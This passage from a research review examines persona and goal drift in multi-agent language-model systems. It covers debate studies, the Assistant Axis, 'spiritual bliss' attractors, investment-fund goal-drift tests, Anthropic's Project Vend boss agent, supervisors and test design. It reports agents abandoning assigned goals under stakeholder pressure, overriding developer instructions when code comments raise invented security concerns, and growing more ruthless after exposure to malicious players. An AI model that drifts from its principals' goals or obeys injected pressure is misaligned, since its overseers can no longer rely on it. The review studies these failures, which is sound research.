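Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, reports an even stronger tendency towards consensus. Two copies of Llama-3.2-3B debated 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. One copy played an "evidence-driven analyst" whose incentive was truth, and the other played a "values-focused ethicist" whose incentive was persuasion. A third model moderated. Reza measured agreement by the cosine similarity of the debaters' final statements, the same measure used in the third section to compare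 personas. The average similarity was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

Those high similarity scores may overstate agreement, because statements can score high just by sharing a topic. Two people who disagree about free tuition will both talk about colleges, debt and taxpayers. Ko and Geiping subtracted the topic average to avoid this problem, but Reza apparently didn't.

In Reza's own examples, scores are high even when the debaters have not reached agreement. In a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, which Reza presents as a breakdown of consensus, the debaters still finished at 0.770. A pair debating whether to abolish the TSA's airport security screening in the United States scored 0.715 after the first round, before most of their convergence. If scores on a single topic usually lie between 0.7 and 1, 0.88 is only a little above the middle of that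 range.

A fair baseline would be the similarity between statements that an analyst and an ethicist wrote about the same topic without reading each other's work, but Reza doesn't report one. Changes within a debate are more informative than the final averages. The TSA pair's similarity rose from 0.715 to 1.000, so those debaters ended with nearly identical statements. The film pair's fell from 0.793 to 0.770. The four extra rounds raised the overall average by only 0.012.

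Some debates between two "contrarian" personas ended between 0.3 and 0.7, so the measure can detect large differences. But those debates used a different model, gpt-oss-20B, and the personas may not be what caused those results.

Nobody assigned the analyst or the ethicist a side, so even real convergence between them wouldn't be stance drift. Both could oppose the TSA while staying in character. Reza's evidence that they stayed in character is that the analyst consistently reported more mental effort than the ethicist, in both short and long debates. The model probably still had the persona in its input when it gave those ratings, so the ratings may reflect the description of an analyst rather than how the analyst argued.

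### Debaters who return to the model's own opinion

An earlier paper, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), looked more directly at whether a debater falls back on the view its model would have had anyway. A model wrote life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposing views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. These characters debated in groups that often included a third agent described only as "You are an American". Before the debate and after each cycle of turns, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The agents couldn't see each other's ratings, so they couldn't copy them.

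The debater cast simply as an American barely changed position, and the two partisan debaters drifted towards it. When the American leaned towards one party, the other party's debater moved the most. Most of the change came in the first cycle. The main results are for GPT-3.5, and two small open models gave similar results.

The American might have persuaded the partisans to shift, so Taubenfeld and colleagues removed it, and the partisans still moved in the same direction. The researchers also paired Republicans with other Republicans. These debaters became more moderate even though no one was arguing for moderation, whereas people who talk only to those who share their politics often become more extreme. This is good evidence that some stance drift comes from the model and would happen with any opponent.

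An experiment with the open model Mistral 7B supports this. The researchers gave it a political character, collected 2,000 of its answers to political questions, and trained the model on them. Debaters running on the retrained model moved towards the views in those answers, although their life stories hadn't changed. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the debaters' attitudes also depended on the underlying model, as well as on the make-up of the group and whether the debaters knew each other's gender.

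Two personas assigned opposite sides of a debate may not defend them equally well. If one side matches the model's default position, the persona arguing the other side has to keep from drifting toward that position.

### Taking on someone else's character

Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national identities and put them in groups of five to discuss international relations. They told some groups to collaborate on an answer and others to debate, with each agent taking a stance and defending it. Each agent answered the question privately before and after the discussion.

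Agents told to defend a position in a debate presented themselves as the wrong nationality in 3.12% of messages, compared with 0.26% when they collaborated. These figures count only explicit statements of the wrong identity, such as "As the French agent", so subtler lapses would add to both.

In one debate about admitting Ukraine to the European Union, the Spanish agent wrote an entire turn as the French agent, although France wasn't in the group. It still argued for admission, the answer it had given privately as Spain, whereas a French agent questioned earlier had opposed admission. This is persona drift without stance drift. The Italian agent kept its persona but changed its stance, arguing against admission as an Italian and then privately switching to the majority's answer.

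Private answers were also less stable after debates than after collaborations. When all five agents started with the same answer, 29.0% of agents gave a different one after a debate and 15.5% after a collaboration. For lone dissenters in groups of five, the figures were 53.5% and 43.5%. Some of these changes must be random, especially in the unanimous groups, where nobody started with another view. After debates, 15.59% of private answers matched neither the agent's original answer nor anything anyone had said, compared with 8.85% after collaborations.

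Baltaji and colleagues found that an agent usually switched nationality right after another message had mentioned one. Perhaps debaters switch more often because they refer to each other's positions more. The study tested only one old model, in groups with a chat manager, so its percentages are weak evidence of what two current models would do.

A two-agent experiment from the same year found a similar transfer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, let two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds with different system prompts. For example, one had to reply in French and the other had to be very happy. The researchers then measured how well the first copy still followed its instruction at each point in the conversation:

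1. They took the conversation up to a given round and replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist.
2. The first copy answered the question.
3. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, here by estimating the probability that it was in French.

On average across 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's, which they could only infer from the partner's messages. Only one of the five categories of instruction concerned characters. The others covered languages, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

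Li and colleagues suggest that models drift from their prompts because of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes each new word. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote its own turn and dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen a little with every new word. The pattern suggests that the partner's text weakens the prompt's influence more than the model's own text does.

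The two declines happened together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. But when the researchers artificially increased attention to the prompt, the models followed it better, for the same loss of general performance, than they did with either alternative tested. One alternative was repeating the prompt before every message from the partner.

### The default assistant inside the model

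Attention explains why a character might fade, but not what replaces it. *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, offers a candidate. Its researchers had three open models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as vectors. They did the same with the models acting as themselves. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

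axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity in the other roles.

The consultant, reviewer and analyst roles lie near the assistant end of the direction, and the bard, trickster and leviathan roles lie far from it. Strengthening the assistant direction made models resist harmful roles, and weakening it made them more willing to take on other identities. Qwen, playing an economist, normally said that Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from, but with the direction weakened it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

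This suggests that a persona like "budget auditor" is close to the default assistant, while the pirate captain and the Zen master from the third section are far from it. If debaters drift back towards the default, those playing the colourful characters should change the most. Nobody has tested this in a debate. The researchers studied models without an assigned character talking to a simulated user, and they worried about drift in the opposite direction, from the assistant towards stranger characters.

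That drift depended on the subject. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. In a debate, the latest message comes from the opponent, so a persona may depend more on that message than on the number of rounds so far.

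The paper's remedy, *activation capping*, changes the model's internal activity *h* whenever its component along the axis *v* falls below a limit τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0).

If the limit is 5 and the component is 3, the formula adds 2 units in the assistant's direction. If the component is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that use characters to get around safety training, without lowering the models' scores on four general tests. It would be a poor way to keep a model in character as a pirate, because it pushes every character towards the assistant.

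### Two Claudes and a feedback loop

A different explanation is that two agents amplify whatever they have in common. One reads a slightly enthusiastic message and answers with a slightly more enthusiastic one, which the other then amplifies in turn. A small difference in how a model responds could therefore decide how a long conversation ends. If every reply strengthened a trait by 10%, the trait would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies (1.1³⁰), whereas if every reply weakened it by 10%, it would almost vanish.

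The best-known example comes from conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic described in May 2025 as reaching a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. IFLScience's *The Spiritual Bliss Attractor* reports that by turn 30 most had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, the interviewer reads out one of the lines, "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn", which is followed by three spiral emoji.

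Those instances had no task, but models sometimes reach the same state when they have one. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that this happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated tests that gave models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Ko and Geiping saw something like it in a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned opposite sides. The copies began by refining each other's positions and ended with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

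Amplification fits the compliments between Gemini and GPT-4o mini well, since both models flatter their partners a lot even when talking to copies of themselves. It fits the stance results less well, because the neutral discussants started with a leaning and a partner who shared it, yet their opinions didn't become steadily more extreme. So amplification, if it occurs, seems to affect tone more than opinions. The assistant axis may also contribute. Conversations about AI's own nature push models away from the assistant persona, and pushing two of the three models far in that direction made them write mystical, theatrical prose.

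Long conversations between models, even between two Claudes, don't always end in spiritual bliss. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests in which two instances of the same Claude model talked freely for 30 turns, with 200 conversations per model. The most common topic for Claude Opus 4 was consciousness, at about 35%. For Opus 4.6, it was whether the conversation was a performance, at about 46%. About half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, which Haiku also tended to discuss in the debate about cell phones.

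## Does a second persona hold an acting agent to its goal?

No published experiment seems to have measured goal drift with and without an opposing persona, so the evidence is all indirect. The closest controlled test used a neutral supervisor, which helped a single agent a little before special training and much more after it. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse. In the best-known real case, a chief-executive persona approved about eight out of nine requests for the kind of leniency it was there to prevent.

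### An AI fund manager under pressure

In 2025, Arike and colleagues tested goal drift by putting models in charge of a fictional investment fund, Apex Capital. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each step of the simulation is one quarter, and the agent gets new prices and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks suit the assigned goal and others suit a competing goal, in this case maximizing profit, and money invested in one group can't serve the other goal.

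The agent then comes under pressure from stakeholders who email complaints about returns, colleagues who ask distracting technical questions, and news articles about how well competitors are doing. Once it has started to drift, it also gets news coverage praising its strategy. No message directly instructs it to change its goal. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness, such as the argument that higher profits would help pension funds, worked best, while blunt demands worked less well.

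The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure. Let φ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. Then

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(pressure),

or 0 if the result is negative. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Because negative results are counted as 0, random variation alone produces a slightly positive average. If there were no real drift, and the differences between paired runs were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected score would be about 0.04. Very low scores are therefore weak evidence of drift, but most of the effects in the study are much larger than 0.04.

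The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a prompt that only stated the goal, they scored 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make money. They drifted from each goal toward the other, so they weren't just returning to one that they all preferred. A stronger prompt, which called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore the other completely, nearly eliminated the drift. Any critic persona should therefore be compared with this alternative, which adds only two sentences to the system prompt.

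The stronger prompt did not always prevent drift. In a second setting, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to buy the right stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking.

Agents also drifted through inaction. After the switch, they had to sell the profitable but polluting stocks they had bought earlier, and Arike and colleagues scored failure to do so separately. For example, if polluting stocks make up 5% of the final portfolio in the baseline run and 45% in the test run, the inaction score is 0.4. These scores were consistently higher than the scores for buying the wrong stocks.

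To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt doesn't explain it. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents mainly copy the pattern of their earlier turns, although most of the correlations supporting this aren't statistically significant. If they are right, a critic has to stop the agent from copying its earlier turns, and repeating the goal may not do that.

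### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In March 2026, *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading test with newer models and a different score:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

On the newer score, a fund with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones gets 0.4. The 2025 formula would give the same proportions 0.2 if the baseline share was 80%, so the two studies' numbers aren't comparable. The newer score is also calculated from the fund's current holdings each quarter, so an agent can return to zero after a mistake.

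The agents had to maximize profit while stakeholders pressed them to protect the environment. Over 30 quarters, every model except GPT-4o mini showed no goal drift or almost none. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had each of the other models continue it for ten more.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the older model's drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal. All the models inherited the same run, so a different run might have given different results.

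GPT-5-mini also failed a harder version, in which the goal changed after 32 quarters and GPT-4o mini kept acting for ten more before the new model replaced it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others mostly identified the goal and invested new money correctly, but they didn't sell the old holdings.

A model's own history can also mislead it. The researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximizing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also switched.

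Inherited drift was much weaker in a second environment, where agents ordered an emergency-room queue with insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Of the models that took over a history of drift under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio, but they note that the models may instead have had different attitudes to the two goals.

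### Is a debate transcript like an inherited history?

A debate also fills a model's input with another agent's text, but labels it differently. In the trading test, the new model continues the run as if GPT-4o mini's trades were its own. In a debate, the opponent's turns arrive as incoming messages, so they are more like the stakeholders' emails, which newer models resisted well.

The debater's own turns resemble the inherited history more closely. Suppose an agent managing a fund for profit debates an environmentalist critic before each trade. In round 2, the agent concedes that the fund could hold a few low-emission stocks, and in rounds 3 and 4 it concedes a little more. Its record now contains a series of its own concessions. If agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns, it may concede further in its next trade. Nobody seems to have tested whether concessions in a debate carry over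 into actions.

Along with the history, the new manager inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and had to sell them. A debate doesn't change the holdings until someone trades, so a transcript is probably less dangerous than a history of bad actions, at least at first.

Continuing from another model's history can also reduce drift. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own, though most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant. A second agent that keeps to the goal might therefore reduce the first agent's drift just by giving it better examples to follow.

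### Customers who start to sell

Incoming messages can still pull an agent away from its role. In *Echoing* (2025), Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. The customer agent's goal was good value within a budget, and the seller agent's was revenue. Each had information the other couldn't see. The researchers call it *echoing* when an agent abandons its assigned identity and mirrors its partner's.

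In one hotel booking, the customer agent began writing as if it were the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel agent didn't correct it and accepted the offer. A person would probably have noticed that the two had switched roles.

Across more than 2,500 conversations, echoing rates ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in all three settings, while GPT-5 echoed in 2–10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Customer agents echoed more than sellers. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and more reasoning effort made no difference.

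These agents had conflicting objectives, as two opposed personas would, but still didn't stay in their roles. The researchers also tested conversations between a doctor and a patient, who had nothing to bargain over, and most models echoed less. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with an echoing rate of 30% in the medical conversations and 11.5% in the sales conversations. The researchers suggest that the doctor's clear authority may have helped the models stay in their roles, so the lower rates don't prove that conflict causes echoing.

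Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, about four fifths of the way through the conversations where it occurred, which averaged 9.6 turns. This timing may reflect the length of these negotiations more than a limit on how long a model can stay in its role. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 echoed least, but when they did, they started around turns 3 and 4.

Explicit instructions didn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60% even when one version of the prompt told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Reminding agents of their identity every few turns disrupted the conversation.

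A stricter message format worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. Each agent had to write a short description of its role in one field and then its message in another, and the harness passed only the message to the other agent. The 9% figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models couldn't combine the format with their tools. It shouldn't be compared with the 70%, since the model with the highest rates wasn't in the test. Still, the result is consistent with the explanation from the trading experiments. An agent that writes "customer" at the start of every turn builds up a history of being the customer that it can then continue.

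Echoing is closer to persona drift than to goal drift, because GPT-4o judged whether the agents' language still fitted their roles. GPT-4o agreed with human raters on 91.1% of the conversations they checked, so small differences between low rates mean little. The study does show that a count of finished tasks can hide echoing. About 93% of all conversations ended in a deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so every case they found was in a finished task.

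### A chief executive for a vending machine

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known attempt to use one agent to keep another to its goal. A version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, giving discounts to almost anyone who asked and selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

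For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a boss, another agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it on a shared channel. In one message, Cash told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and banned pricing below a 50% margin.

This was supervision rather than a debate. Neither agent had a side to defend, there were no set rounds, and no judge chose between them. But the two personas did conflict, because Cash was meant to protect the profits that Claudius kept giving away.

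After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. The fall in discounts alone would therefore give too favorable a picture of Cash's performance.

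Cash didn't keep Claudius focused on the shop either. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", much like the "spiritual bliss" conversations in the previous section. In one exchange, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" after almost 13 hours, and Claudius replied with an even grander message. They were still listing revenue and other business results, but their celebration did nothing for the business.

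In another case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price changed. A staff member then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. The model may well have known about the law, which is a popular piece of trivia, but neither persona was assigned to look for legal problems.

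The shop did start to make money. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive, and that pressure from above might have been a hindrance. The reason it gives is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Both personas probably had the same eagerness to please, and a job title didn't remove it. The notes to Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with the founders of Andon Labs, mention that systems of several agents similarly tend to converge back into "helpful assistant" behaviour.

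Anthropic credits other changes instead. The company prompted Claudius to use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and gave it records of what each item had cost. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise and was more successful than Cash, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation of roles. More forceful prompts eventually stopped most of the overnight chats and unwise discounts.

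The evidence against Cash is also weak. Anthropic also upgraded the model, added new tools and opened more locations, and staff got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic didn't run a second shop without a chief executive for comparison. So we can't tell how much Cash helped or hurt, though we know it approved most of the leniency it could have stopped.

### A supervisor that steps in

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, comes closest to a controlled test of a second agent. In the paper, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B searched Wikipedia to answer questions and often got stuck on a subtask. In one example, it identified the actress it needed in its first search but then made three more searches about the same film.

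After each of the agent's steps, a supervisor running on Qwen3-8B made a quick yes-or-no estimate of whether intervening would change the outcome. If the estimate was high enough, the supervisor reasoned at more length and intervened. The researchers trained it by going back to points in earlier runs, trying several interventions at each, and rewarding those that led to better answers than leaving the agent alone.

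They compared this with a supervisor that only made a plan at the start and one that only checked the answer at the end. They also tried the steering supervisor on a team of five agents with different roles, where it received only the messages that one agent passed to the next. The table gives the change in F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of an answer match those of the correct answer. Without any supervisor, the single agent scored 42.7 and the team 42.5.

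| Supervision | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, plan at the start | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| One agent, check at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| One agent, steering during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Team of five, steering at about a quarter of turns | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Team of five, steering at every handoff | −7.1 | +5.3 |

For a single agent, a supervisor stepping in during the work was more effective than planning or final checks, with about one intervention per question. An untrained supervisor did the most damage when it had to intervene at every handoff in a team, which then needed an average of 24.1 turns per question instead of 9.2. The trained supervisor avoided this, so the training mattered more than having a second agent.

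The researchers scored the agents' answers, not how far the agents strayed from their goal, so the result doesn't directly measure goal drift. The supervisor was a stronger model than the agent it watched, and some of the gain may come from its better ideas about what to search for next, even when the agent hadn't drifted. When the trained supervisor stepped in as often as possible, the gain for a single agent rose to 17.1 points, which could also be because the stronger model was doing more of the task.

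Training explains part of the gain, since the trained and untrained supervisors ran on the same model and intervened about equally often. The trained supervisor also produced gains of 5.9 to 15.8 points in three other models that weren't used in its training. But it had no persona and wasn't told to oppose anyone, so the study isn't evidence that an opposing persona would do as well.

### When a critic could restore a goal

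A critic has the best chance of helping if the acting agent has lost its goal entirely. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal is missing from the text the agent later works with, from *binding drift*, in which the goal and the thing it applies to are both still in that text but the agent no longer connects them. Commitment drift might happen when a harness shortens a long history and drops the original instructions. A critic with the goal in its system prompt could restore it, but so could a harness that repeats the goal.

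The fund managers who kept the wrong stocks already knew their goal, so a critic that told them to maximize profit would give them no new information. It would be more useful to point out that stocks from the old strategy still make up 40% of the fund. The critic can get this number from the account without reading the agent's past reasoning, which also makes the critic less exposed to the drift.

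It may help to detect drift with ordinary code. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) warns that if one model both judges an agent's work and advises it, any bias in the judgement carries over into the advice. Its system therefore uses a deterministic algorithm to compare the agent's behaviour with defined patterns of drift, and calls a model for advice only when the algorithm finds a match. For a coding agent that is allowed to edit only certain files, a developer could add an even simpler check that every edit is to a permitted file.

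A check of this kind also keeps the critic from commenting when nothing is wrong. As with flips in a debate, constant objections do more harm when the agent is usually right. If 5% of the agent's steps are off course and every mistake is equally harmful, a critic that comments on every step has to correct bad steps at 19 times the rate at which it spoils good ones to break even.

Vend also suggests giving the critic a specific job. An instruction such as "Check whether this contract is legal" poses a question with an answer, and would have been a natural check on the onion contract. "Be a tough chief executive" leaves the model to decide what toughness means, and Cash apparently took it to include enthusiastic messages and hundreds of approvals. Using a different model as the critic might also help, since two copies of the same model share weaknesses, but nobody has tested this for goal drift.

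### When a critic could spread drift

A critic can also make the acting agent's goal worse. This could happen gradually if the two agents come to share a mistaken understanding of the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this *shared-understanding drift*. Each agent checks its work against the other's messages, and their shared interpretation moves away from what the owner meant. For example, if a shopkeeper agent and its boss agent both start treating refunds as good service rather than lost money, each approval makes the next one seem more normal.

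There are no good measurements of how quickly this happens. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports, for example, that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that had drifted, but its figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not observations of working agents.

Game experiments offer some evidence that agents can pick up each other's attitudes. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better by cooperating. One player, whose persona was simply "a competitive game player", answered a questionnaire about its attitudes before and after each game. In some games the other two players had the same persona, and in other games one was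 benevolent and the other was malicious and allowed to lie.

The researchers also tried two kinds of reminder before every turn. One repeated the system prompt, and the other added statements that the model had strongly agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the player's agreement that the ends justify the means.

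| Model | Same personas | Mixed personas | Prompt repeated | Prompt and own values repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +19 | +28 | +36 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +10 | +31 | +37 | +20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −7 | −7 | +8 | −15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

DeepSeek and Llama became more ruthless, especially when one opponent was malicious, and the benevolent player in the same games didn't prevent this. Qwen and gpt-oss became slightly less ruthless, so the effect varies by model. These results come from a questionnaire, which measures attitudes, and an agent's later actions might not change in the same way.

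Repeating the prompt made DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen more ruthless. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the prompt leaving out the model's gentler traits. A simpler explanation is that the prompt calls the agent a competitive game player, and repeating this before every turn may make it more competitive. In that case, the reminder worked but the stated goal was incomplete. A critic that keeps repeating a badly written goal could have the same effect. A shopkeeping agent reminded only of profit margins, for example, may neglect other things its owner wanted but didn't write down.

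A critic may also appeal to something the agent values more than its instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up either value. The pressure came from comments in the code, and violations tended to increase as the agent saw more of these comments.

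A critic with the persona of a security engineer would produce such arguments constantly, and its messages would seem more authoritative than a comment in a file. The critic might be right that the developer's instruction is unsafe. But the agent would also be vulnerable to invented security concerns, which the researchers warn an attacker could use to override legitimate instructions. To tell real concerns from invented ones, the agent would have to check the claim itself or ask the developer.

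## How should a two-persona setup be tested?

A good test would run the same questions through every combination of persona, opposition and exchange, because no single comparison can show which of the three affected the results. It would also need thousands of questions, whereas many debate studies use 100. Drift is harder to test than accuracy because every available measure can count a sensible change of mind, or just a change in writing style, as drift.

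### Eight combinations and two controls

Suppose a developer wants to know whether two personas, a budget auditor and a minimalist architect, answer questions better by debating each other. Each question has two options, one right and one wrong but plausible. The same model plays both personas, and each persona writes an answer with reasons three times. A judge with a fixed prompt then reads each persona's last answer and picks an option.

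The developer needs four kinds of pair: two copies without personas, two copies with the same persona, two different personas, and two copies assigned opposite options. Each pair runs twice. In one version the agents read each other's answers, and in the other each agent gets the same request to reconsider but sees only its own earlier answers. The ingredients then separate as follows:

| Ingredient | Comparison |
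|---|---|
| Second answer | two plain copies revising alone, against the first copy's last answer |
| Persona | two auditors revising alone, against two plain copies revising alone |
| Difference between personas | auditor with architect, against the average for two auditors and two architects |
| Opposition | plain copies assigned opposite options, against plain copies free to choose |
| Exchange | agents that read each other, against the same agents revising alone |

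The third row needs both same-persona pairs because one persona may be worse at the task. If the architect reasons poorly, an auditor and an architect will do worse than two auditors, however useful their differences are.

In the opposition row, only the judge's verdicts can be compared, because assigning the sides always makes one debater right and the other wrong. This also means someone always argues for the right answer. The free pairs don't have that advantage, and it disappears in real use if neither side is right.

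None of these rows alone tests the main claim for two-persona debate, that exchange helps more when the personas differ. That claim concerns a difference between two differences:

(different personas with exchange − different personas alone) − (same persona with exchange − same persona alone).

If debate raises the mixed pair's score from 70% to 75% and the matching pairs' scores from 70% to 73%, the difference between the personas added 2 points to the gain.

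One control is a vote over seven independent answers, which takes as many model calls as a three-round debate between two personas plus a judge. If the debate beats two agents revising alone but loses to this vote, its mechanism is interesting but it has no practical use.

In the other control, a neutral reminder replaces the second persona. In place of each opponent's turn, the agent rereads the question or goal, with filler to match the usual length of a turn and no new argument. This control matters most for agents that take actions. An agent managing a fund, for example, could get a critic every quarter, a reminder every quarter, or neither. If the reminder keeps the agent to its goal as well as the critic does, the critic's character and arguments are unnecessary. The reminder has to state everything the owner wants.

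Giving a debate and a vote the same number of answers doesn't fully equalize their token budgets. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debaters usually generated about as many tokens as voters but had to read roughly ten times as many. On the hardest questions, debaters generated only 0.6 times as many tokens as voters, because agents that had read their peers' answers reached a conclusion sooner. Experimenters should therefore report the number of answers, the tokens generated and the tokens read.

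### How many questions?

When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. McNemar's test, the usual check, compares the number of questions that only the first method got right with the number that only the second got right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned that this comparison can reliably detect only large improvements when the test set is small.

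Let *d* be the share of questions on which exactly one method is right, and *g* the true difference in accuracy. The required number of questions, in the form given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% *power*. Suppose a debate is right and a vote wrong on 7% of questions, and the reverse happens on 5%. Then *d* is 0.12, *g* is 0.02, and

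*N* = 7.85 × 0.1196 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,350.

With 100 questions, the developer would expect the debate to win on 7 and lose on 5, a gap that luck could easily produce. The test would detect the real difference only about 9% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of such experiments the worse method would score higher. To have 80% power with 100 questions, the true difference would have to be between 9 and 10 points, and most differences between debate formats and voting are smaller.

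Twelve percent may be too low for debates, because they change so many answers. In Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi's comparison of a two-agent debate with a vote, exactly one of the two methods was right on 28% of the questions. At that rate, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 5,500 questions. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about a different kind of test, that smaller differences can be detected when two methods seldom disagree.

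Measuring the difference between two differences takes still more data. If the two differences vary independently, each as much as in the example, detecting 2 points takes about 4,700 questions and detecting 1 point takes almost 19,000. An experiment with ten arms also allows 45 pairwise comparisons, so the developer should choose a few in advance. With four planned comparisons and a stricter limit on false alarms to match, the number of questions needed rises from 2,350 to about 3,330.

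Kotawala also found that it is easy to underestimate the number of questions needed. Several standard calculators assume that each method answers different questions. Multiplying their output for one method by 1 minus the correlation between the methods' scores gives about half the required number. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

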